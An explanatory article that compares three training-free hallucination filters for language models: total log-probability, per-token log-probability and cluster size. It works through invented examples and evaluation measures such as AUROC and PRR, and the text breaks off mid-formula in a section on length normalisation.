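# Comparing sample-based hallucination filters for language models: log-probability, length-normalised log-probability and cluster size

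## What does a hallucination filter rank, and how do the three scores work?

A hallucination filter examines a language model's answers and holds back those most likely to be false. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. They write just as fluently when they lack the facts, so readers can infer very little from an answer's tone about whether it is true.

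A sample-based hallucination filter puts the same question to the model several times, scores each answer and ranks the answers by score. This is simpler than looking answers up in a reference source. Three of the possible scores need no training. Total log-probability measures how probable the model makes the answer as a whole. Per-token log-probability divides that total by the number of tokens, the pieces of text that make up the answer. Cluster size counts how many of the sampled answers share the same meaning. The three scores can rank the same answers quite differently, even though they all seem to measure the model's confidence. Much of the published evidence is about closely related scores rather than these three.

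This kind of work is known more widely as uncertainty quantification. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compare 21 such methods and treat rejecting high-uncertainty outputs as a primary use for them.

### Hallucinations and confabulations

A hallucination is an answer that presents something false or unsupported as fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confident, plausible falsehoods. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation and for his birthday. It gave three different answers to each question, all of them wrong.

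Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call an answer a confabulation when it is both false and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the computer's random choices). For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. A blog post with the same title from the same Oxford research group, OATML, describes a test based on this definition, which is to ask again with a new seed and see whether the answer changes.

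A result from Kalai and colleagues partly explains why a false answer should be unstable across repeated runs. They prove, in a simplified setting, that after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, it must hallucinate on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the model has not learned one, nothing in its training favours any of the 365 possible dates, and repeated runs may well give different answers.

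A model can also repeat the same falsehood on every run, for example when it has learned a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition, along with lies told in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. A filter that looks for disagreement among answers will find none in these cases, so the name "hallucination filter" is somewhat broader than what this family of methods can detect.

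### From token probabilities to a finished answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it uses the question and the answer so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities. This repeats until the rule picks a special token that marks the end. Ou and colleagues use separate notation for the token probabilities and the decoding procedure that turns them into text. The distinction is useful here because log-probabilities come from the token probabilities, while cluster size also depends on the decoding procedure.

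The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.20. To avoid multiplying hundreds of small numbers, programs in practice add the logarithms of the probabilities. Here the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.69, or about −1.61, which is the natural logarithm of 0.20.

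Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding rule, picks the most probable token at every step. Its output, the greedy answer, is the same on every run, barring ties and technical noise, but it may not be the most probable answer overall. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while another opening token has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the 0.6 token and produces an answer with probability 0.30, even though starting with the other token can produce an answer with probability 0.36.

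A filter that compares several answers needs variety, and variety comes from sampling: the rule draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. One complete answer drawn in this way is a sample. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $p(i)$ is the model's probability for token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the rule draws from

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}.$$

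A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at $T = 1$, their probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Farquhar and colleagues took ten samples per question at temperature 1, but allowed only the 50 most probable tokens at each step (top-K sampling), and of those only the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 0.9 (nucleus sampling). They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, which comes close to the greedy answer, and marked it right or wrong as the model's best attempt. They did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, so small changes probably matter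 little, but large ones must affect any score that counts samples. In the three-token case above, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the leading token's share of draws from 60% to 78% without any change to the model itself.

### The three scores

Write $x$ for the question and $s$ for an answer made of the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_N$. The total log-probability is

$$L(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

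where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. No probability exceeds 1, so every term is zero or negative, and a better score is one closer to zero. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, use the same quantity without the logarithm, as a joint probability, and present it as the natural counterpart of the confidence that an image classifier attaches to its chosen label. Elsewhere it goes by "sequence probability" or "sequence likelihood".

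The per-token log-probability divides by the length:

$$\bar{L}(s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

Length-normalised log-probability is the average log-probability per token. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) takes the exponential of this average, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a number between 0 and 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average. Neither change affects the ranking, provided that lower perplexity is treated as better, so a filter that uses perplexity withholds the same answers as one that uses per-token log-probability.

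Cluster size needs several samples. Draw $M$ answers, sort them into groups that mean the same thing, and give each answer the number of samples in its group. Dividing by $M$ gives the cluster share:

$$\text{share}(s) = \frac{|C(s)|}{M},$$

where $C(s)$ is the cluster that contains $s$. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses this quantity under the name "semantic probability". The sorting depends on an equivalence test, usually a question to a second model about whether each answer implies the other. Farquhar and colleagues go a step further and compute the entropy, or spread, of the probability across all the clusters, which they call semantic entropy.

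The log-probability scores and the cluster share are more closely related than they appear. Suppose a model puts some probability on "Paris", some on "It's Paris" and some on "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of the meaning as the sum over all such wordings. It estimates this sum by sampling at temperature 1 and counting, which gives the cluster share. Total log-probability scores one wording at a time, so if a fact has many natural phrasings, each phrasing's score reflects only part of the meaning's probability.

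Pooling answers into clusters has drawbacks. Cluster share is uninformative with one sample and can change only in steps of 0.1 with ten, whereas a log-probability can be computed for a single answer and can take practically any value. Cluster share also gives every answer in a cluster the same score, so a separate rule is needed to choose which wording the user sees.

### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers. A model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and produces ten samples. The arithmetic ignores end-of-text tokens.

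| Answer | Times drawn | Tokens | Probability | Total log-probability | Per-token log-probability | Cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 3 | 1 | 0.30 | **−1.20** | −1.20 | 3 |
| Canberra | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.61 | **5** |
| It is Canberra | 2 | 3 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.54 | **5** |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | 4 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.58 | **5** |
| The capital of Australia is the city of Melbourne. | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | −3.00 | **−0.30** | 1 |
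| Perth | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.00 | 1 |

Total log-probability ranks "Sydney" first because it is the most probable single string, at 0.30. The model gives Canberra a higher combined probability, 0.50, but splits it across three wordings. Greedy decoding also wrongly answers "Sydney" if the remaining tenth of the probability is scattered over many other openings, because "Sydney" is then the most probable first token.

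Per-token log-probability ranks the Melbourne sentence first, at −0.30, compared with −0.54 for "It is Canberra". The Melbourne sentence is six times less probable than "Sydney", but its log-probability is divided by ten tokens. Most of those tokens repeat the question or follow from grammar, so they can be nearly certain whichever city comes at the end. The score also separates answers that agree, ranking "It is Canberra" second and "Canberra" alone fifth.

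Cluster size ranks Canberra first, with five of the ten samples. It is the only one of the three scores that gets the answer right, but this isn't evidence in its favour, because the example was designed to make the scores disagree. They often agree. If the model had given the single token "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, that answer would have ranked first on total log-probability and almost surely on cluster size. The Melbourne sentence, still at 0.05, would have needed at least 29 tokens to beat it on length-normalised log-probability. The question is also artificial. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely hallucinate on the capitals of countries, because these appear so often in training text.

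### Choosing an answer and withholding an answer

A filter can use a score in two ways. It can choose among the samples for one question, as in the table, where it compares only answers about Australia. Or it can take one answer to each of many questions and decide which answers to withhold. It then compares an answer about Australia with answers about protein targets and football finals, so a given score has to mean the same thing for every question.

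Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which measures how widely the possible answers to a question scatter, from confidence, which applies to a question together with one particular answer. They object that earlier work often conflated the two by using a question's uncertainty to predict whether a given answer was right. Semantic entropy is a measure of uncertainty. It takes one value for the whole set of ten samples, so it can be used to flag the Australian question as uncertain but not to rank Canberra above Sydney. Total log-probability, per-token log-probability and cluster size each score a particular answer, so they can be used to try to flag uncertain questions and to rank answers.

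In the scheme of Nakkiran and colleagues, the largest cluster supplies the answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence score. Other systems use the greedy answer and sample only to decide whether to show it. Such a system can make an error if it scores the greedy answer by the size of the largest cluster, because the greedy answer may belong to a smaller one. In the Australian example, the greedy answer is "Sydney", whose cluster has a share of 0.3, while the largest cluster is "Canberra", with a share of 0.5. The filter would then give "Sydney" a score of 0.5 instead of 0.3.

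Withholding also requires a threshold, and the right one depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, model the choice as a game with a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns $1 - \tau$ points, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it earns $p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$ on average, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when $p$ exceeds $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.85$, a mistake loses 0.85 points and a correct answer earns 0.15. Canberra, with its share of 0.5, would be withheld at that threshold and shown at $\tau = 0.4$, provided that a share of 0.5 means an even chance of being right. A score that matches the probability of being right in this way is calibrated. Ranking only requires that right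 answers tend to score above wrong ones, and Lin and colleagues treat overconfidence as a separate problem that one can correct afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues tested perhaps the smallest possible cluster filter. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system releases the first answer; otherwise it abstains. With two samples, the cluster share can only be 1 or one half, and the filter withholds everything below 1. On 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly without the filter and 61% with it. Going by the published scores, its wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, correct answers fell from 49% to 42% and wrong ones from about 44% to about 14%. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest drop in correct answers, 13 percentage points, while its wrong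 answers fell by about 32 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 3 points of correct answers, but its wrong answers fell by only about 10 points.

These filters removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but they all lowered accuracy as leaderboards usually measure it, with abstentions counted as failures. Whether a filter is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so the right threshold for a hospital would differ from the one for a trivia game.

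### How researchers judge a filter

According to Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, the standard test runs a model on questions with known answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and checks whether the score separates the two groups. The marks contain errors. They also record only whether an answer is wrong, so an answer marked wrong is not necessarily a hallucination. Terven and colleagues point out, for example, that an answer can fail an exact comparison because the reference list lacks a valid alternative name.

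The most common summary of such a test is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Five of the ten Australian samples are right and five are wrong, which makes 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. On total log-probability, every Canberra answer scores higher than Melbourne and Perth but lower than all three copies of "Sydney", so the right answer ranks higher in 10 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.40. Per-token log-probability ranks the right answer higher in 14 pairs, an AUROC of 0.56, and cluster size does so in all 25, an AUROC of 1.00.

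However, published AUROCs are almost never computed within a single question. They usually take one answer from each of several hundred or several thousand questions, so they measure how well a score works for withholding answers. A high AUROC of this kind doesn't guarantee that the score is good for choosing among answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, for example, can separate easy questions from hard ones very well, but it gives every sample for a given question the same value, so all pairs tie and its AUROC within that question is exactly 0.5.

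AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, while a working system uses one. Rejection accuracy, the accuracy on the answers left after the filter drops the worst-scored ones, is closer to what a user would notice. Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, report it for the best-scored 80% of answers. Farquhar and colleagues compute it at many cut-offs and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call AURAC. They warn that AURAC depends more than AUROC does on the model's original accuracy. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time will have an AURAC of about 0.9 even if its filter drops answers at random.

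Two rejection curves can also cross. Farquhar and colleagues tested filters on 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4. The discrete version of semantic entropy, which uses only cluster shares, had higher AUROC and AURAC than a method that asks the model whether a claim is true. But when each filter rejected the 20% of claims it scored worst, the second method had slightly higher accuracy on the remaining claims.

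The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, removes most of the dependence on the model's starting accuracy by comparing the filter with the worst and best that one could reasonably expect. Imagine 100 answers, 60 of them right, and a filter that drops 20, of which 15 are wrong. Accuracy on the rest is 55 out of 80, or about 69%. Dropping 20 at random would leave it at 60% on average, and dropping 20 wrong ones would raise it to 75%. The filter has covered about 58% of the distance between chance and perfection. PRR makes the same comparison over the whole curve instead of at one cut. In the form that Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, give,

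$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unc}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}},$$

where each AUC is the area under a curve of average answer quality against the share of answers rejected. The three curves belong to the score under test, to random rejection and to an oracle that always rejects the worst remaining answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses the same formula. Quality can be a grade instead of a plain right or wrong, which makes PRR handy for translations and summaries, where AUROC would first need a cut-off between good and bad.

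An earlier version of the ratio appears in Malinin and Gales (2020), *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, a study of translation and speech recognition. A value of 1 means ideal rejection, 0 means the score does no better than chance, and a negative value means it ranks bad outputs above good ones. Malinin and Gales stress that the ratio allows comparison between models with different error rates. Their curve tracks the error left in the whole set if a human corrects each rejected output, while Vashurin and colleagues track the quality of the outputs the filter keeps.

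*ReDAct* (2026), a study of when a small model should hand a decision to a larger one, uses another variant of PRR. It counts only the first 50% of rejections, because average quality can look misleadingly high once a filter has rejected most of the outputs. PRR values from different studies are therefore not necessarily comparable, even when the studies use the same name for the measure.

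## What does total log-probability measure, and what does it assume?

The total log-probability of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model produces exactly that string when given the question. Changing a comma or a capital letter makes a different string, with its own probability.

An answer's total log-probability includes the probability that the model ends the text there. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts a probability of 0.8 on the opening "vatican". This is the probability that the answer starts with "vatican", so it also covers "vatican city". Suppose the model then ends the text with probability 0.25. The exact answer "vatican" has a probability of 0.20 and a total log-probability of −1.61, whereas a program that left out the ending would compute −0.22.

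The score uses the model's own token probabilities, which differ from the rates at which a system sampling at temperature 0.5 produces each string.

### From scoring rules to the most likely string

Researchers had used the probability of the most likely answer as a baseline for some time without much justification. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter) gives the best theoretical justification for this score so far.

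Statisticians use proper scoring rules to grade forecasts. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the forecaster's stated probabilities and the actual outcome. The rule is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest average penalty, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry. Under the zero-one score, the penalty is 0 if the outcome the forecaster considered most likely happens and 1 if it doesn't. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of a 51% and a 99% chance of rain get the same penalty.

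A rule for grading forecasts can measure uncertainty if we draw an answer from the language model and calculate the expected penalty. Ideally the forecast being graded would come from the true model, but that model is unknown, so the derivation averages over all possible parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit the training data. The expected penalty is then the sum of an entropy term and a divergence term. The entropy term is the penalty that would remain if the given model's probabilities were the true ones. The divergence term is the extra penalty from not knowing the true parameters. It is very hard to estimate for modern models, which have billions of parameters, so Aichberger and colleagues follow earlier work and keep only the entropy term.

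The logarithmic score turns that term into Shannon entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over everything the model might write. Applied to whole strings, this is predictive entropy; applied to clusters of meaning, it is semantic entropy. The zero-one score gives something simpler. If $y^*$ is the model's most likely string, the penalty is 0 with probability $p(y^* \mid x)$ and 1 otherwise, so on average it is

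$$1 - p(y^* \mid x).$$

In the Australian example, the most likely string is "Sydney", at 0.30, so the uncertainty is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) obtains the same expression for ordinary classifiers. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) derives it from decision theory. If only an exact match counts, the best guess is the most frequent answer, and its expected error is one minus its frequency.

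Taking the logarithm leaves the ranking of questions unchanged and gives

$$M = -\max_{y} \log p(y \mid x),$$

which information theorists call the min-entropy. It is never larger than the Shannon entropy. Computing it exactly would mean searching all possible strings, and with vocabularies of over a hundred thousand tokens the number of strings explodes after a few steps. Aichberger and colleagues therefore take the maximum at each token instead of over the whole string:

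$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

G-NLL stands for the negative log-likelihood under greedy decoding, which is the total log-probability of the greedy answer with the sign reversed. No string is more probable than the most likely one, so G-NLL is never lower than $M$. In the earlier case where greedy decoding found a string of probability 0.30 and missed one of 0.36, G-NLL is 1.20 and $M$ is 1.02.

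The "outcome" in the derivation is another draw from the model, so $1 - p(y^*)$ is the chance that a new sample differs from the most likely string. This equals the chance that the most likely string is wrong only if the correct answer is distributed like a sample from the model. That assumption fails when the model has learned a common misconception.

The derivation works equally well for meanings. Applied to clusters, it gives one minus the probability of the most likely cluster, and the natural estimate of that probability is the largest cluster's share of the samples. For Australia, the result is 0.50 instead of 0.70, and the most likely answer is Canberra instead of Sydney. The theory therefore supports cluster size as much as it supports total log-probability. The string version has the advantage of needing only one generation instead of many. Aichberger and colleagues leave a detailed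 study of the cluster version to future work.

### Why a maximum is easier to estimate than an entropy

Estimating the maximum by sampling takes just one lucky draw. Let $P$ be the combined probability of all strings whose log-probability lies within $\epsilon$ of the best. The chance that $N$ independent samples all miss this group is $(1-P)^N$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth if

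$$N \ge \frac{1}{P}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

An entropy is an average over everything, including rare strings with very low log-probabilities, which a small sample usually misses. If all log-probabilities lie between $a$ and $b$, the matching guarantee for samples drawn from the model itself is

$$N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

In the Australian example with $\epsilon = 1$, "Sydney", "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" are all within 1 of the best log-probability, so $P = 0.70$ and five samples are enough for 95% certainty. For the entropy, with the same $\epsilon$ and certainty and log-probabilities between −30 and 0, the formula gives about 1,660 samples. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the entropy bound covers the worst case and fewer samples are often enough. But sampling at a low temperature or dropping rare tokens increases the difference. Both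 make the most likely strings easier to find, but estimating the entropy then requires reweighting the samples, which can make the estimate much noisier.

The advantage depends on the model assigning high probability to a few strings. If the near-best strings for an essay question have a combined probability of one in a million, the first formula gives a sample size of about three million.

Aichberger and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 possible tokens and four-token strings, small enough to compute the right answers exactly. Across 2,000 randomly generated distributions, entropy estimates from few samples varied widely, while greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum. In further runs with up to 100 tokens, greedy decoding found the maximum in every setting but one, where keeping two candidates at each step was enough. They chose distributions to resemble those of language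 models, and in the 20-token case two tokens share about 85% of the probability at each step on average. That is probably realistic for a short factual answer, but less so for the first word of an essay.

### Which string should a filter score?

If the theory is right, a string closer to the most likely one should give a better uncertainty score. Aichberger and colleagues tested this on trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each question, they generated one string by random sampling at various temperatures, by greedy decoding or by beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the best of them. They used the string's negative log-likelihood as the uncertainty score and measured AUROC. Greedy decoding did significantly better than random sampling. Beam search did slightly better still, but it takes more compute because a beam of five has to follow five strings.

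Another of their tests complicates this result. They also generated answers using beam search with five beams, on TriviaQA and two other question sets. AUROC hardly changed for short phrases, but for full sentences it fell for all six models, from an average of about 0.62 with greedy decoding to about 0.57. The two decoding methods produced different answers, so this isn't a clean comparison of scores, but it suggests that searching harder for the most likely string is not always worthwhile.

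The derivation justifies scoring the most likely string, but not an arbitrary sample. The negative log-probability of a random sample is a one-sample estimate of predictive entropy, which is the harder quantity to estimate. In the Australian example, a filter that scores one random sample could give the same question a score anywhere from −1.20 to −3.00, depending on which answer it draws. A filter that decides whether to withhold an answer should therefore score the output of a single greedy decoding run, or at least use the highest log-probability among its samples, which is −1.20 here.

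Averaging the samples' scores doesn't solve the problem. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) note in *CoCoA* that the average often does worse than the score of the one answer the user will see. They point out that an average describes the model's whole spread of answers and may describe that particular answer poorly.

The TriviaQA test does not settle whether a sample's log-probability predicts that the same sample is correct. The comparison methods had the same results however the scored string was generated, which suggests that the answer being judged stayed the same. If so, the experiment is only evidence about how to decide which answers to withhold.

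### Paraphrases divide the probability

A model's probabilities over all strings add up to 1, so different wordings of one answer split the probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this for multiple-choice questions. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, with "USA" and "Canada" as options, GPT-3 gave "USA" the higher probability. When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it gave "Canada" the higher probability. The ranking changed because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the name, not because of anything to do with population.

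The effect also distorts comparisons between questions. Suppose the answer to one question has a single usual wording with probability 0.60, and the answer to another has six wordings with probability 0.15 each. The second answer has a total probability of 0.90, but each of its wordings has a log-probability of only −1.90, compared with −0.51 for the first answer. A filter based on total log-probability would withhold the second answer, even though it is more probable.

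How much this matters depends on how close the top two options are in probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the total probability of all synonyms of an answer minus the probability of the listed string. For "Canberra" in the Australian example, that is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. According to the paper, competition cannot change the model's choice if all unlisted strings together hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. In this example, "Sydney" has 0.30 and "Canberra" has 0.20, so the gap is 0.10. Other strings hold 0.50, so competition could change the choice, and it does.

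A right answer can have a low probability because its wording is rare. Holtzman and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". This correction can also promote a wrong answer whose wording is rare. For the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33% to 58%, but lowered it on the easier half of another science test, ARC, from 74% to 63%.

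### Every extra token lowers the score

Each token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so longer answers tend to score lower whatever they mean. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in models that sort texts into categories, where categories with longer names are at a disadvantage. If every token has probability 0.95, a 5-token answer has probability 0.77 and a total log-probability of −0.26, while a 40-token answer has probability 0.13 and a total of −2.05.

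Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, study systems in which several language-model agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On one multiple-choice question about the advantages of multicellular organisms, an agent chose the right option in a short reply that scored about −13. After reading the other agents' answers, it chose the same option again with a longer explanation and scored about −41. By this measure, the second reply was roughly a trillion times less probable than the first.

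The length penalty is a mistake on some tasks but not others. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin and colleagues took 2,000 examples from each of several datasets and fitted straight lines to show how uncertainty and answer quality changed with length. With Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty based on total log-probability rose with length. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so the penalty only adds error there. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, longer answers were less accurate, presumably because harder problems need more steps. Summaries got slightly better with length, so the penalty was in the wrong direction.

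So total log-probability can do well in a test partly because it depends on answer length. *TokUR* (2025) compared scores for detecting faulty reasoning on three sets of maths problems, including a baseline that used only length and ranked shorter answers as more reliable. This baseline was competitive, and dividing log-probability by length lowered the AUROC of the log-probability score.

Li and colleagues went further and separated the two effects, in 20 combinations of agent system, model and test:

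| Score for the final answer | Mean AUROC | Mean AUROC among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 0.621 | 0.584 |
| Token count alone | 0.663 | 0.560 |

Token count alone separated right answers from wrong ones better than total log-probability did. Among answers of similar length, total log-probability was only modestly useful for telling them apart. When Li and colleagues added it to a statistical model that already used length, AUROC rose by less than 2 percentage points on average, and the gain was significant in only 5 of the 20 settings. Most of the answers were long and showed their working, so the finding may not apply to one-word replies. Still, a study that reports success for total log-probability on reasoning tasks should also report how well length alone performs. Dividing by length is the obvious fix, but it creates other problems.

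The length penalty also creates a problem for the theory, because the most likely string may be empty. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used an exact search to find the most likely output of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, for each of 1,000 prompts. This output was empty for 70.7% of the prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model trained to follow instructions.

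Length is only part of their explanation. They show that even a perfectly trained model's most likely output can be bad if its training data contain a little repetitive noise. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and the data sometimes contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most likely output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ possible abstracts, each with a tiny probability. One bad example in a trillion is then more than enough to make a bad output the most likely, although sampling from the model would almost never produce it.

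G-NLL may therefore work partly because greedy decoding fails to find the most probable sequence, which can be an empty answer. Greedy decoding picks the most probable first token, so it returns an empty answer only if ending the text immediately is more probable than any other first token.

### Doubts about wording and questions with many right answers

Total log-probability combines uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing. Suppose a model gives a city a probability of 0.98, but the opening words before it have a probability of only 0.25 because several other openings would do. The answer has a probability of about 0.25 and scores −1.41. In an answer to another question, the opening has a probability of 0.90 and the name that follows has a probability of only 0.40. That answer has a probability of 0.36 and scores −1.02. The filter would rank the second answer as more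 reliable, although the uncertainty there is mainly about the fact.

This probably helps explain why G-NLL did better on short phrases than on full sentences in Aichberger and colleagues' tests. Its average AUROC was about 0.72 for phrases and 0.62 for sentences when a language model marked both. A short phrase consists mostly of the fact in question, while a sentence adds words that could easily have been different.

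Some questions also have many right answers. For example, there are ten prime numbers below 30. If a model is asked to name one and picks evenly among them, each answer has a probability of 0.10 and a score of −2.30. Every answer is correct, but each scores far below the false answer "Sydney", at −1.20. Adding up the probabilities of paraphrases would not help, because 7 and 23 have different meanings. Cluster size has the same problem.

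### When the score is sound

Total log-probability is most trustworthy for short answers with one standard wording, such as a year, a surname or a city. If the prompt asks only for a city's name and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.88 and "Canberra, Australia" 0.03, the probability of the string "Canberra" is close to the 0.91 probability of its meaning. A single greedy answer then gives nearly the same information as a large set of clustered samples. The exact search by Yoshida and colleagues is consistent with this. When LLaMA-7B's most likely output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual request with a single answer.

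High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. A string's probability cannot exceed the probability of its meaning, so a high score guarantees that the model also gives the meaning a high probability. If a string's total log-probability is above −0.69, it has more than half of the probability, and no rival meaning can be more probable, however many paraphrases it has. A low score could come from doubt about the fact, several possible wordings, length or a question with many right answers, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

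*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) gives similar advice for a score that combines answer probabilities with differences in meaning. It recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers, because the raw probabilities of long answers become very small. The choice made little difference on short answers to questions about images.

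## What does dividing by length repair, and what does it break?

Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens removes the automatic penalty on long answers. If every token has probability 0.95, a 5-token answer and a 40-token answer both score −0.05. The division doesn't change the ranking of answers of equal length, so it can help or hurt only when the answers being compared differ in length.

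### A score that is no longer a probability

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\bar{L}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i = \log\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token. The quantity inside the last logarithm is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is the probability that each token would need if all the tokens were equally likely and the answer as a whole kept its probability. The false Melbourne sentence in the Australian example has ten tokens and a probability of 0.05, so its geometric mean is 0.74. But there is no event to which the model gives a probability of 0.74.

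The geometric means of different answers don't add up to 1 either. For the six strings in that example they add up to about 2.4, and the three wordings of "Canberra" alone add up to 1.35, so a vote over samples that uses them as weights is not adding probabilities. In *MARS*, Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) make the same point about length-normalised scores in general, and note that earlier work had nevertheless used them in place of probabilities.

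Dividing by length also means that a score above −0.69 no longer guarantees that a string has more than half of the model's probability. The Melbourne sentence has a per-token log-probability of −0.30, but the model gives 95% of its probability to other strings.

### From choosing translations to detecting errors

Dividing by length became common in machine translation, where the aim was to choose among candidate translations of one sentence. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) explains why total log-probability does this badly. Every extra word lowers the total, while an empty translation's total includes only the log-probability of ending the text. In one of the paper's examples, the empty translation scored −10.1, and the correct translation had fallen below that by the third step. A beam search that keeps enough candidates will eventually return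 the empty translation.

They measured the quality of their Russian–English system with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. The system scored 24.9 with a beam of 10 but only 3.7 with a beam of 1,000, when 37.3% of its translations were empty. Dividing by length raised the scores to 26.2 and 25.3. Adding a fixed reward for each word instead raised them slightly more, to 26.5 and 25.7.

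Murray and Chiang found one aspect of the division strange: it changes the model without any corresponding change in training. The model learned to assign probabilities to whole sentences, and nobody trained it to make their geometric means meaningful. Division by length is also only one of many possible corrections. Google's translation system divided the total by

$$\frac{(5+m)^{\alpha}}{(5+1)^{\alpha}},$$

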